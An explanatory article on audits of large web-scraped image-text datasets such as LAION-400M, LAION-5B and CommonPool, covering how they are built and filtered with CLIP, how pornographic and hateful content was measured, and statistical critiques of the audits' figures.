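# Audits of large image-text datasets such as LAION: harmful content, imbalance and the question of release

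## How image-text datasets are built from the web and what an audit examines

An image-text dataset is a collection of images, or links to images, each paired with text that serves as its caption. Developers use these datasets to train image generators like Stable Diffusion, which turn written descriptions into pictures, and vision-language models, which relate pictures to words. The largest datasets hold billions of pairs. No team of annotators could write that many captions, so builders use software to collect images and captions together from web pages, and people look at only a tiny sample of the pairs.

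For a while, only companies had collections of this size. OpenAI trained its model CLIP on 400 million pairs and did not release them. LAION, a German nonprofit, published a collection of about the same size in 2021 because, according to *LAION-400M* (2021), no public dataset was large enough to train such models from scratch. LAION-5B followed in 2022, and CommonPool, from a research project called DataComp, in 2023. These public releases let outsiders examine the data. A dataset audit examines what a dataset contains, rather than what a trained model produces. Audits of these collections have found pornography, slurs, child sexual abuse material, personal documents and uneven representation of the world's population.

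### From a web page to a row in a table

LAION-5B pairs images from the web with captions, such as a picture of a dog in the snow with the caption "sun snow dog". The pairs came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of around three billion pages roughly every month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe software that read the snapshots' metadata files, which list the image tags on every page. An image tag holds the address of a picture file and sometimes an alt text, a description for screen readers and for when the image does not load. The software kept the tags that had an alt text, guessed the language of the text, and passed the addresses to about 300 small rented machines, each able to try 10,000 links in ten to fifteen minutes.

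The next filters needed little computation. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, lists them in order for the earlier collection. The software dropped any pair whose text had fewer than five characters, whose image file was smaller than 5 kilobytes, or whose address and text matched those of a pair it already had. This is a loose test for duplicates, because the same photograph with the same caption counts as a new pair if it appears on another website at a different address.

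Then CLIP scored how well each caption fitted its image, and pairs that scored below a threshold were removed. CLIP also supplied the NSFW tag, a label for sexually explicit images. For LAION-400M, the software compared each image with a list of category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". If the two best-matching words were both sexual, the image was tagged "NSFW"; if only one was, "UNSURE"; otherwise, "UNLIKELY". The software deleted flagged images whose caption or content suggested children or animals and kept the rest. LAION-5B replaces the three tags with a classifier's score between 0 and 1, and its curators again chose to mark offensive images and let users decide whether to use them. For CommonPool, the DataComp group instead judged about 19 percent of its downloads unsafe and discarded them.

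LAION published LAION-400M as a 50-gigabyte table. Each row holds an image's web address, its caption, a licence if the software found one, the NSFW tag, the CLIP score, and the image's width and height. Because of licensing, LAION did not publish the images, which take up 10 terabytes even when shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. Anyone who wants them has to use a tool to download each one from the site that hosts it.

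Two audits of LAION-400M done some years apart examine the same captions but somewhat different sets of images, because web pages disappear and images are replaced. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a copy they had collected in September 2022, a year after the release. It contained 375,689,394 pairs, about 91 percent of the original. This loss is usually called link rot. A site's owner can also put a different picture at an old address, so the DataComp group publishes a fingerprint of every image in CommonPool to help users detect swaps.

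### CLIP, cosine similarity and the threshold

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. To compare the two, CLIP uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

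$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

In training, CLIP receives a batch of N pairs at a time (OpenAI used N = 32,768) and computes the similarity of every image with every text. N of these combinations are real pairs and the remaining N² − N are mismatches. The training then lowers the following quantity, in which x stands for image vectors, y for text vectors, and τ for a learned number that sets how sharply differences count:

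$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(x_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(x_i,y_j)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image i among all captions in the batch. A second term does the same with images and texts swapped.

This formula only compares similarities, so the loss would stay the same if every similarity in the batch rose by 0.1. A CLIP score of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and LAION's curators had to find a cut-off by eye. For LAION-400M, they tried several values and checked how well the texts fitted the images. They found 0.28 and 0.29 acceptable in many cases but chose 0.3 to be careful. For LAION-5B, they lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English captions and used 0.26, with a multilingual version of CLIP, for all others. This filtering alone removed around 90 percent of 50 billion candidates.

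DataComp's standard CLIP filter ranks image-text pairs by score and keeps the top 30 percent. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of that filter, reports a cutoff score of 0.281 with the CLIP model that LAION had used and 0.243 with a larger one. The data are the same in both cases, so thresholds from different CLIP models cannot be compared directly.

A caption can also get a high CLIP score and still be false. In *Multimodal datasets*, an early outside audit of LAION-400M, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) ran CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption that correctly described an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M's filtering rule would keep the false caption and discard the true one. Birhane and colleagues made up these captions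 to show that such reversals happen, and a few invented examples cannot show how often they happen in the real data.

They also objected more broadly to LAION's use of CLIP to select data for training new models like CLIP. The image-text pairs that CLIP scores as good matches become the training data for later models, and because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, outsiders cannot trace the source of a given pattern in its scores. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that filtering with CLIP brings its flaws and biases into the dataset, but argue that human checking would be intractable at this scale. OpenAI's documentation put any deployed use of CLIP out of scope. Whether filtering a research dataset counts as deployed use is arguable, but the case that it doesn't is weaker once a commercial image generator has been trained on the result.

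### Sizes, parts and uses

LAION-5B has three parts. LAION-2B-en holds 2.32 billion pairs with English captions. LAION-2B-multi holds 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, with Russian the most frequent at 10.6 percent. In the remaining 1.27 billion pairs, the software could not clearly identify the language, often because the caption is just the name of a product or a place.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built CommonPool for *DataComp*, a competition in which research groups choose the training data while the training procedure stays fixed. This required a large, mostly unfiltered pool. They collected about 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and text from Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion, and got 16.8 billion. Removing unsafe content left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of images from common test sets left 13.1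 billion, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random. The pool was not filtered with CLIP, so an auditor can compare the pairs a CLIP filter keeps with those it removes, which the LAION tables do not allow. Their best selection from the pool, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs.

| Dataset | Year | Pairs | Rule for the fit of image and caption | Models known to have used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
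| LAION-400M | 2021 | 413,871,335 | CLIP score of 0.3 or more | Imagen (in part), OpenCLIP |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | 0.28 or more for English, 0.26 for the rest | Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenCLIP |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | none | no commercial model confirmed |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | 1.4 billion | top 30 percent by CLIP score, and resemblance to ImageNet pictures | DataComp's own CLIP models |

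OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and Imagen is an image generator from Google. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B-en and on two smaller selections from LAION-5B, one chosen for high resolution and one for visual appeal. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that Midjourney, another image generator, was also trained on LAION-5B, and that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Most of those users are unknown because companies often do not disclose what they train on.

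Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and warned against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models. LAION-400M and CommonPool came with similar advice, but both were released under CC-BY 4.0, a licence that permits commercial use, so the advice was not binding.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5,526,641,167 image-text pairs. People who want the dataset must state their affiliation (LAION, 2024).

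### Why alt text describes images badly

People write alt text for many purposes besides describing a picture. Search engines use it as a main way to index images, so many site owners fill it with whatever they hope will attract visitors. Hong, Kohno and colleagues cite figures for the home pages of the million most popular websites, where 22.1 percent of images have no alt text and 10.9 percent of the images that do have it carry something useless, such as "text" or "blank". Alt text is far rarer on social media. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of 9.2 million tweets, of which only 0.1 percent contained any.

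Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Google built a dataset of this kind for their model ALIGN, which they describe in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They found alt texts such as "1920x1080", "alt_img" and "cristina", and removed any text shared by more than ten images. This filter removes the least informative texts, but others remained, such as "file london barge race 2 jpg".

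The CLIP filter removes much of the junk. When LAION's curators checked 3,456 pairs from the finished LAION-400M by hand, they counted three bad captions. But "sun snow dog" would pass such a check, even though it names the subject and leaves out nearly everything else. Captions of people are often just as thin, so Girrbach and colleagues consider text alone inadequate for finding out who is in the pictures.

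### "Scale beats noise"

Dataset builders knew about these problems but argued that scale could compensate for them. The team behind ALIGN gathered 1.8 billion image-text pairs with very light filtering and reported that the size of the collection could make up for its noise. Wrong captions tend to be wrong in different ways, while correct captions for pictures of dogs agree with one another, so the errors should average out over enough pairs. Their evidence was a model that beat CLIP at matching images with texts. Birhane and colleagues objected that this argument recasts careful curation as a mere obstacle to growth.

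Averaging removes only random errors. If captions for pictures of one group of people are skewed towards pornography, collecting ten times as many captions will reproduce the skew, and the model will learn it more reliably. Even the ALIGN team did not rely on scale alone and removed pornographic images before training.

Gadre and colleagues directly tested how the selection of data affects accuracy. They trained the same model, with the same amount of computing, on different selections from CommonPool and then had it classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, without further training. The model got 72.3 percent right when trained on all 12.8 billion pairs, 76.4 percent with the 3.8 billion that had the highest CLIP scores, and 79.2 percent with the 1.4 billion of DataComp-1B, which it went through about nine times. Size still helps somewhat when the filtering is similar. Schuhmann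 and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION-2B-en reached 75.4 percent, against 73.9 percent for one trained on LAION-400M. But selection mattered more than size, at least for sorting pictures into categories. These scores don't measure how much harmful content, such as slurs, a dataset contains.

### What an audit examines

An auditor can inspect a pair's image, caption, source address, and the fit between image and caption. The published table contains the captions, the addresses, and a CLIP score for the fit. Birhane and colleagues downloaded it and searched 414 million rows for words, and an auditor can similarly count which websites the images come from. Inspecting the images takes much more work. The auditor has to download them before the links stop working and then run a classifier over them, because there are far too many to look at, and the classifier's mistakes affect the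 audit's numbers.

None of the four is enough on its own. A caption search misses explicit images with innocent captions, and an image classifier misses harmless images with obscene captions. Birhane and colleagues found a whole category of the latter in LAION-400M.

Curators are usually the first to check a dataset, and their checks tend to be small. In a sample of 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M, 12 images were sexually explicit. The automatic tagger caught 4, missed 8, and wrongly flagged 73 harmless images. Schuhmann concluded that explicit images made up less than 1 percent of the data and that the tagger's errors were therefore not an issue. But 1 percent of LAION-400M is over four million images, and 12 explicit images are too few to estimate the tagger's miss rate well.

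Companies sometimes audit their own data before release. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset from the AI company Jasper. After running several filters, they took a small set of known explicit images, checked by hand the 100 most similar images left in the data, and found nothing harmful. This test is sensible, but it can only find material that resembles the starting examples.

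Most of what the public knows about these datasets comes from outsiders, largely university researchers. They choose their own questions, but the work can be hard on them. Birhane and colleagues described nausea and headaches from going through the material, and they worked away from their offices so that coworkers would not see the screen.

Audits of image datasets are older than LAION. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, presented 79,302,017 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels from the internet, labelled with 75,062 English nouns from a lexical database called WordNet. Nobody had screened the nouns for offensive terms. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane examined the collection and found nearly 2,000 images labelled with the N-word, as VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported, as well as photographs taken up women's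 skirts. In response, the three creators withdrew the dataset and asked everyone to delete their copies. In their statement, which The Next Web (2020) printed, they said the collection was too large, and the pictures too small, for manual inspection to help. ImageNet, with over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, had similar problems with its labels, which its own curators audited. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) concludes that at most 158 of the 2,832 categories for people should remain. Two years later, Birhane and colleagues found leading developers still training on the unfiltered version. ImageNet's curators could remove a bad category along with all its images, but alt text doesn't come from a fixed list, so each caption has to be judged separately.

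### How things stand in 2026

Newer open datasets such as MONET are designed to do better on several of these points. Jasper's researchers started from 2.9 billion pairs in existing open collections, mainly LAION-2B-en and a similar set called COYO. They dropped small and unattractive images, near-duplicates, pictures from stock-photo sites, and any image that at least one of three classifiers flagged as explicit. They kept LAION pairs only if those pairs were also in the stricter version of Re-LAION. Four models then wrote new captions, some short and some very detailed. The whole process took about 175,000 hours of graphics-processor time, most of it for the captions, and left 103.8 million pairs, less than a fiftieth of LAION-5B. Around 46 million of the images come from LAION, and nearly 14 million were made by image generators. Audits of LAION's images are therefore still relevant to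 MONET, much more so than audits of LAION's captions.

The leading companies' training sets remain closed. OpenAI has still not released the data behind CLIP, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the LAION family as the most common substitute. LAION's list of models with undisclosed data includes OpenAI's GPT and DALL-E, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It also includes Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose developers publish the model but not its training data. Whether openness is worth its risks is disputed. Auditors can study only published datasets. How far their findings apply to closed ones depends on filtering steps that the owners mostly do not describe.

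## Measuring sexual content by search and word matching

LAION-400M came with a search page where visitors could type a few words and see matching images from the dataset. Soon after the release, users complained that harmless queries brought up pornography. In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues followed up these complaints by running their own searches. They then counted words in the published table to find out whether the problem came from the search page or the data.

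### What the search page returned

Queries with no sexual meaning returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. The queries included "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty", "mummy", "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), and the adjectives "big" and "small". Some of the images showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities.

These searches prove that LAION-400M contained such images, but they give little indication of how many. The search page turns a query into a CLIP vector and returns the entries with the closest vectors, however few of them match the query. A few dozen pornographic pictures among 414 million are therefore enough to fill a screen.

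The search results also depend on how CLIP measures the closeness of words and pictures. If CLIP had learned from OpenAI's data to place the word "Latina" near pornography, the page would show pornography first even if nearly all the pictures of Latina women in LAION-400M were ordinary. As some evidence for this, Birhane and colleagues pointed to a single unit in one version of CLIP that responds most strongly to sexual pictures and phrases, which suggests that OpenAI's unpublished training data contained pornography. But the results would look the same if CLIP had not learned this association and most of the pictures captioned "Latina" really were pornographic.

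### Counting words in captions and addresses

To measure sexual content without CLIP, Birhane and colleagues selected every row of the table whose caption contained "Desi" (a word for people and things from the Indian subcontinent), "Nun" or "Latina". They then counted the rows whose caption or web address also contained "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" or a common obscenity. They also recorded LAION's NSFW tag for these rows.

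| Word in caption | Matches | With a listed term | Tag: NSFW | Tag: UNSURE | Tag: UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

Of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs with a listed term, only 164 (1.4 percent) were tagged "NSFW", while 79 percent were tagged "UNLIKELY". Birhane and colleagues concluded that the tag was an unreliable filter.

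The shares in the table can be consistent with LAION's statement that less than 1 percent of the dataset was explicit. The three words occur in only 89,051 captions, about 0.02 percent of the collection, so even if every pair with a listed term were pornographic, the overall rate would hardly change. But a low overall rate is little reassurance, because a model learns what "Latina" looks like mainly from images whose captions contain the word.

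### What the word list matches

The reliability of the 34.1 percent figure depends on how the matching worked. The paper describes a simple string match and does not specify whether terms had to match whole words. If they did not, "hot" would match "photo", "hotel" and "shot", "sex" would match "Essex" and "unisex", and "rape" would match "grape". Web addresses would add more false matches, because many websites keep their pictures in a folder called "photos".

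Birhane and colleagues probably did not count "Desi" when it appeared inside longer words. If they had, "design" would have matched, and 414 million captions full of product descriptions would have produced far more than 34,516 matches. They may also have matched the sexual terms only as whole words, but that rule works poorly on web addresses, where words often run together.

Matching whole words can also produce false positives. "Adult" is a clothing size, so a nun costume in adult medium would count as sexual content, and "hot" can describe a snack. The list lacks "nude" and "naked", and it has "xxxx" rather than the "xxx" that pornographic sites usually use. The true shares could therefore be higher or lower than the reported ones.

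Running the same list over captions that contain unrelated words, such as "Swedish" or "plumber", would have given a baseline for how often the terms turn up by accident. Without one, the three words can only be compared with each other. If accidental matches were equally common for all three, they could explain at most 16.4 percentage points of each share, because that is the whole share for "Nun". That would leave about 18 points for "Desi" and 12 for "Latina". Nuns' costumes are one reason to doubt that accidental matches are equally common.

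The published counts also allow a stricter test, which keeps only pairs that have both a listed term and the tag "NSFW" or "UNSURE". The tag depends on the image and the word list on the text and address, so their errors should mostly have different causes. This test flags 17.6 percent of the "Latina" pairs, 7.1 percent of the "Desi" pairs and 6.8 percent of the "Nun" pairs. These shares are far above 1 percent, and they leave out any pornography that the tagger misclassified as harmless. The basic finding, that pornography is concentrated around certain words for women and ethnic groups, probably holds despite the weaknesses of the word list.

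The 1.4 percent is much less reliable as a measure of the tagger, because it shows only how often two crude tests agree. The 9,327 "Desi" pairs tagged "UNLIKELY" presumably include both missed pornography and ordinary photographs from addresses with "photo" in them, and telling them apart would require looking at the images. Birhane and colleagues wrote that filtering needs much more sophisticated methods than theirs. They pointed to Conceptual Captions, a smaller Google dataset whose builders ran pornography detectors on both images and texts.

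### Why an accurate tagger can still fail

Schuhmann checked the images in 3,456 pairs by hand and found that the tagger was right 97.7 percent of the time. Only 12 of the images were explicit, so a program that labeled every image safe would have been right 99.7 percent of the time. When explicit images are this rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a classifier recognizes harmless ones.

Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall is the share of explicit images that the classifier finds, here 4 of 12, or 33 percent. Precision is the share of flagged images that are explicit, here 4 of 77, or 5 percent. With only 12 explicit images in the sample, the classifier's true recall could lie anywhere between about 14 and 61 percent. LAION had described the classifier as set to miss few explicit images, even if that meant more false alarms, yet it missed two thirds of those in this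 sample. Scaled up to LAION-400M, 12 in 3,456 gives a rough total of 1.4 million explicit images, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.5 million.

For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect NSFW images. They gathered about 682,000 training images, most of them by searching LAION-400M for images whose CLIP vectors were close to those of keywords for five classes: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (explicit drawings in the style of Japanese comics) and sexy. The last three classes counted as NSFW. A first version, tested on 1,000 hand-checked images from each class, caught 96.45 percent of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of the others.

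Three fifths of those test images were NSFW, which is nothing like the web. If a share *p* of all images is explicit, and a classifier catches a share *r* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

In the test set, where 60 percent of images are harmful, precision is 95 percent. If only 1 percent were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 11 percent, so about nine of every ten flagged images would be harmless.

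Schuhmann and colleagues then switched to a small network that takes CLIP vectors as its input. They report that the final classifier flagged 3 percent of images in the finished dataset. It must therefore raise fewer false alarms than the first version, which would have flagged nearly 8 percent of the harmless images. But 3 percent is the share of images flagged, and the share that are explicit could be well above or below it.

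LAION gives inconsistent advice on using the scores. It warns users in the paper not to rely on them to create a truly safe subset, but in the appendix it cites the results on the search page as grounds for confidence that a generator trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images.

The final classifier also wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran it on photographs they assumed were harmless and counted every score above 0.7 as a false alarm. It flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people. In Conceptual Captions, it flagged 18.5 percent of the pictures showing women and 0.66 percent of those showing men. In MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the rates were 5.1 and 0.8 percent.

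Some of the Conceptual Captions pictures may be suggestive, since they come from the open web. The MSCOCO result is harder to explain this way, and the gap there is still more than sixfold. The researchers covered random parts of the flagged pictures and found that faces affected the score most, especially women's faces. They did not measure how much pornography the classifier misses, because they lacked a reliable labelled collection and had ethical objections to downloading one.

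If someone repeated the 2021 audit using image scores instead of words, the classifier's false positives would inflate the count of explicit images linked to words for women, which is the association the audit was designed to measure.

### Explicit pairs left in CommonPool

The DataComp group discarded the images and texts that its classifiers flagged, so any explicit content left in CommonPool is what the filter missed. To check how much remained, Hong and colleagues picked 100,000 of the dataset's source websites at random and sorted them by topic with a service from the internet company Cloudflare. The service returned categories for 94,428 sites, which supplied roughly 400,000 image-text pairs.

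Of these pairs, 4,104 came from sites in the NSFW category, which covers violence and extremism as well as pornography. Hong and colleagues read the captions without opening the images and found that 211 were sexually explicit. DataComp's CLIP filter would have kept 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs, including 11 of the 211 with explicit captions.

They then scaled these counts up to the full 12.8 billion pairs. The share from NSFW sites is 4,104 in 400,000, or 1.026 percent, which makes 131 million pairs. For a simple random sample of pairs, the standard error of that share is

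$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01026\times 0.98974}{400{,}000}}\approx 0.00016$$

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 127 to 135 million pairs. The paper gives 129 to 130 million, which is much too narrow. For explicit captions, the same calculation gives 6.8 million, with an interval from 5.8 to 7.7 million. The paper's interval of 6.3 to 7.2 million extends about one standard error on either side.

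Even the recomputed intervals are too narrow, because Hong and colleagues sampled websites and every pair takes its category from its site. Additional pairs from the same site therefore add no independent evidence. With an average of 4.2 pairs per site, the 400,000 pairs carry about as much information as 94,428 independent ones. This makes the interval twice as wide, running from about 123 to 140 million. The calculation assumes that all sites are the same size, but a few large pornographic sites could be included in or left out of the sample by chance, which would widen the interval further. Explicit captions also cluster by site, though less completely, because not every caption on a pornographic site is explicit.

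The 131 million figure probably overstates the number of pornographic pairs, since about 95 percent of the captions from NSFW sites contained no explicit English text. The 6.8 million figure is better read as a minimum, because it omits explicit captions in other languages, explicit images with captions that are not explicit, and anything explicit on sites in other categories. Even that minimum means that millions of explicit captions probably got past a filter designed to remove them.

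### Words for sexual identity

The 2021 word counts covered an ethnic term, a religious one and a term for Latin American women. In *SoUnD Framework* (2023), Díaz, Dev and colleagues at Google Research looked at words for sexual identity in LAION-400M. The framework lists analyses for finding out who appears in a dataset and what surrounds them. The team located identity terms in the captions, sorted the captions by topic with one classifier, and used another to detect sexual content in the images.

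The words that appeared most often with queer identity terms were other queer identity terms, but the leading topics were largely sexual. The leading topics for "heterosexuality" were also largely sexual, and the most frequent was "LGBT Porn". The link to pornography therefore extends beyond words for minorities. One likely reason is that people seldom mention sexual orientation when captioning ordinary photographs, while pornographic sites use such words as categories.

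Díaz and colleagues warn that removing sexual content could delete nearly half of the instances of some identity terms and leave a model trained on the rest with far fewer examples of the people those terms describe. They suggest adding other examples to restore the balance, or keeping the sexual texts but tagging them so that a model can learn to recognise such content without producing it.

They present this as a toy example and give no error rates for their classifiers. Those errors could matter a lot. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four participants in a community workshop on content moderation argued that automated classifiers flag queer bodies whatever the context. This is four people's judgement rather than a measurement, but if they are right, a filter for sexual content would also remove some content that isn't sexual.

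### Inappropriate images beyond pornography

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) proposes a way to find a wider range of inappropriate images than pornography detectors, which are not designed to detect images of a lynching or a swastika. A datasheet is a standard questionnaire that documents a dataset, and its sixteenth question, in the version used here, asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. The method, known as Q16, uses a dataset of moral judgements to adjust the prompts given to CLIP so that CLIP picks out potentially inappropriate images. A second model then captions these images, and a word cloud of the captions shows what kinds of things they depict. The paper applies the method to ImageNet and OpenImages, another large image collection.

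Schuhmann and colleagues ran Q16 on the English part of LAION-5B and made a word cloud from the existing alt texts of the images it flagged. Pornographic terms were prominent, as were terms related to weapons, murder, slavery, racism and hate. The cloud also featured Halloween costumes, zombies, films and comics, which the method tends to flag too. A word cloud can help a curator decide where to look, but it doesn't show what share of the images are harmful or separate them from false alarms.

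Q16 and LAION's pornography classifier both depend on CLIP, so they may miss some of the same images. Both also score only the image. The audit *Into the LAION's Den* found that even strict filtering by image-based NSFW scores left some hateful and aggressive captions in the data.

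## Measuring hateful captions and whether they grow with dataset size

The ALIGN paper had argued that a larger dataset makes up for bad captions. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether larger datasets also contain a higher share of hateful text. It compared the captions of LAION-400M with those of LAION-2B-en, which has 5.6 times as many pairs, and reported that hateful content had increased by nearly 12 percent. The Mozilla Foundation (2023), where Abeba Birhane was a fellow, announced that AI companies were "disproportionately scaling the amount of hateful content" as they built larger datasets. *Into the LAION's Den*, a November 2023 revision of the paper, keeps the comparison and adds an analysis of image tags.

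The two datasets do differ in the way the paper reports. It is much less clear that size is the reason.

### How the Hate Content Rate works

LAION published LAION-400M in 32 files and LAION-2B-en in 128. Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 captions at random from each file, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, less than 1 percent of either dataset. They needed only the published tables, not the images, which would have taken up 6.2 terabytes for LAION-2B-en.

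They then ran every caption through pysentimiento, an open-source toolkit with a classifier for misogyny and racism. The classifier gives each text three scores between 0 and 1: how likely it is to be hateful, to target a specific group, and to be aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions whose score exceeds a chosen threshold *t*:

$$\mathrm{HCR}_k(t)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(p_{k,i}>t)$$

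Here N is the number of sampled captions, p is the score of caption i for type k (hateful, targeted or aggressive), and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A combined version counts a caption if any of its three scores exceeds the threshold.

These are some of the captions that the two versions of the paper give as examples:

| Caption | Hateful | Targeted | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
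| "slave punished by angry blond mistress" | 0.967 | 0.891 | 0.919 |
| A headline starting "Biden's Spending Will Go To Illegal Immigrants" | 0.902 | 0.024 | 0.449 |
| A plea to tell a man to "BURN these pants!!" | 0.401 | 0.262 | 0.517 |
| A T-shirt with "shut up and be a don like nancy" | 0.395 | 0.559 | 0.128 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first two captions count as hateful, the third only as aggressive, and the fourth only as targeted. The combined version includes all four. So the rate covers text ranging from pornography and partisan headlines to jokes about trousers.

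Neither version of the paper gives pysentimiento's error rate on alt text. Even if it wrongly flagged only two in every thousand harmless captions, those captions would make up about two thirds of everything it flagged in LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which hate-speech classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African-American English as abusive. They know of no research on how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English.

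The classifier also scores captions without the images, so it cannot reliably tell whether the word "gorilla" is an insult to a person in the photograph or a plain description of the animal. The June version reproduces several LAION images with captions that contain the word and that pysentimiento flagged as hateful, and discusses them as part of a long history of comparing Black people to apes.

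### From 298 to 344 in 100,000

At a threshold of 0.5, the combined rate was 0.298 percent for LAION-400M, with a 95 percent interval from 0.292 to 0.304. For LAION-2B-en it was 0.344 percent, with an interval from 0.341 to 0.347. Birhane and colleagues obtained their 12 percent by comparing the nearer ends of the two intervals:

$$\frac{0.341-0.304}{0.304}\approx 0.12$$

This figure is deliberately cautious because it compares the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset with the lowest plausible rate for the larger one. The estimated rate is 15 percent higher in the larger dataset, or between 13 and 18 percent higher allowing for sampling error. LAION-2B-en has about 46 more flagged captions per 100,000 than the smaller dataset.

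At these rates, the full LAION-400M would contain roughly 1.2 million flagged captions and the full LAION-2B-en roughly 8.0 million. Most of the increase comes from the dataset's larger size. At LAION-400M's rate, LAION-2B-en would have had 6.9 million flagged captions, so the higher rate accounts for only 1.1 million of the additional 6.7 million. The difference in rates is still enough to mislead someone who audits a small dataset and assumes that its successor is equally clean.

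LAION-2B-en had the higher rate at every threshold, not just 0.5, and for all three types of speech. Hateful text was the most common type, and aggressive text was by far the rarest, at no more than 0.04 percent in either dataset.

Both versions of the paper give 0.298 and 0.344 percent as the combined rates and also as the rates for hateful text alone. The combined and hateful-text rates can't be exactly equal, because the captions about the trousers and the T-shirt count towards only one of them. The difference may be too small to show after rounding, or one pair of numbers may be mislabelled.

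Birhane and colleagues also computed a separate rate for each of the 160 files. For hateful text, the rates ran from 0.26 to 0.33 percent in the files of LAION-400M and from 0.297 to 0.382 percent in those of LAION-2B-en. A t-test found that the averages differed by much more than chance could explain (t = 14.48). This mostly repeats the earlier evidence, although they present it as further evidence. If each file is a random slice of its dataset, samples of 100,000 captions with a true rate of 0.298 percent should mostly give results between 0.26 and 0.33, the spread they found in LAION-400M. A test on the pooled captions already gives a statistic of about 13.

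The paper's very large effect size has a similar explanation. Cohen's d, here 2.64, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which in this case measures variation between files rather than between captions. Sampling four times as many captions from each file would have halved that standard deviation and doubled the effect size, with no change in the datasets.

They also warn that the intervals assume independent captions, while web pages link to one another and share content. Random sampling largely solves this problem for estimating the rate in one dataset, but not for using that rate to predict what another part of the web contains.

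### Hateful captions next to explicit images

LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5 on its image classifier's score for removing the most explicit pictures. *Into the LAION’s Den* uses this threshold to divide the sample from LAION-2B-en and reports how many captions on each side score above 0.5 for each type of speech:

| Type of speech | Share among pairs tagged explicit | Share among all other pairs |
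|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Targeted | 2.71% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive | 0.22% | 0.00% |

A caption is therefore about 26 times as likely to count as hateful if its image has the explicit tag. The paper still calls the link slight, because the correlation between the image score and the hateful score is only 0.227, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations tend to be low when one of two rare things is much rarer than the other. If both scores were reduced to yes or no, their correlation could not exceed roughly 0.37 even if every hateful caption belonged to an explicit image, because most explicit images would still have captions that weren't hateful.

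The table also makes it possible to work out how many hateful captions would survive a filter that looks only at images. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, 2.9 percent of the pairs in LAION-2B-en score above 0.5 on the image classifier. The surviving share is then

$$\frac{0.971\times 0.24}{0.971\times 0.24+0.029\times 6.25}=\frac{0.233}{0.414}\approx 0.56$$

So a user who deleted every image tagged explicit would remove about 44 percent of the hateful captions and keep 56 percent.

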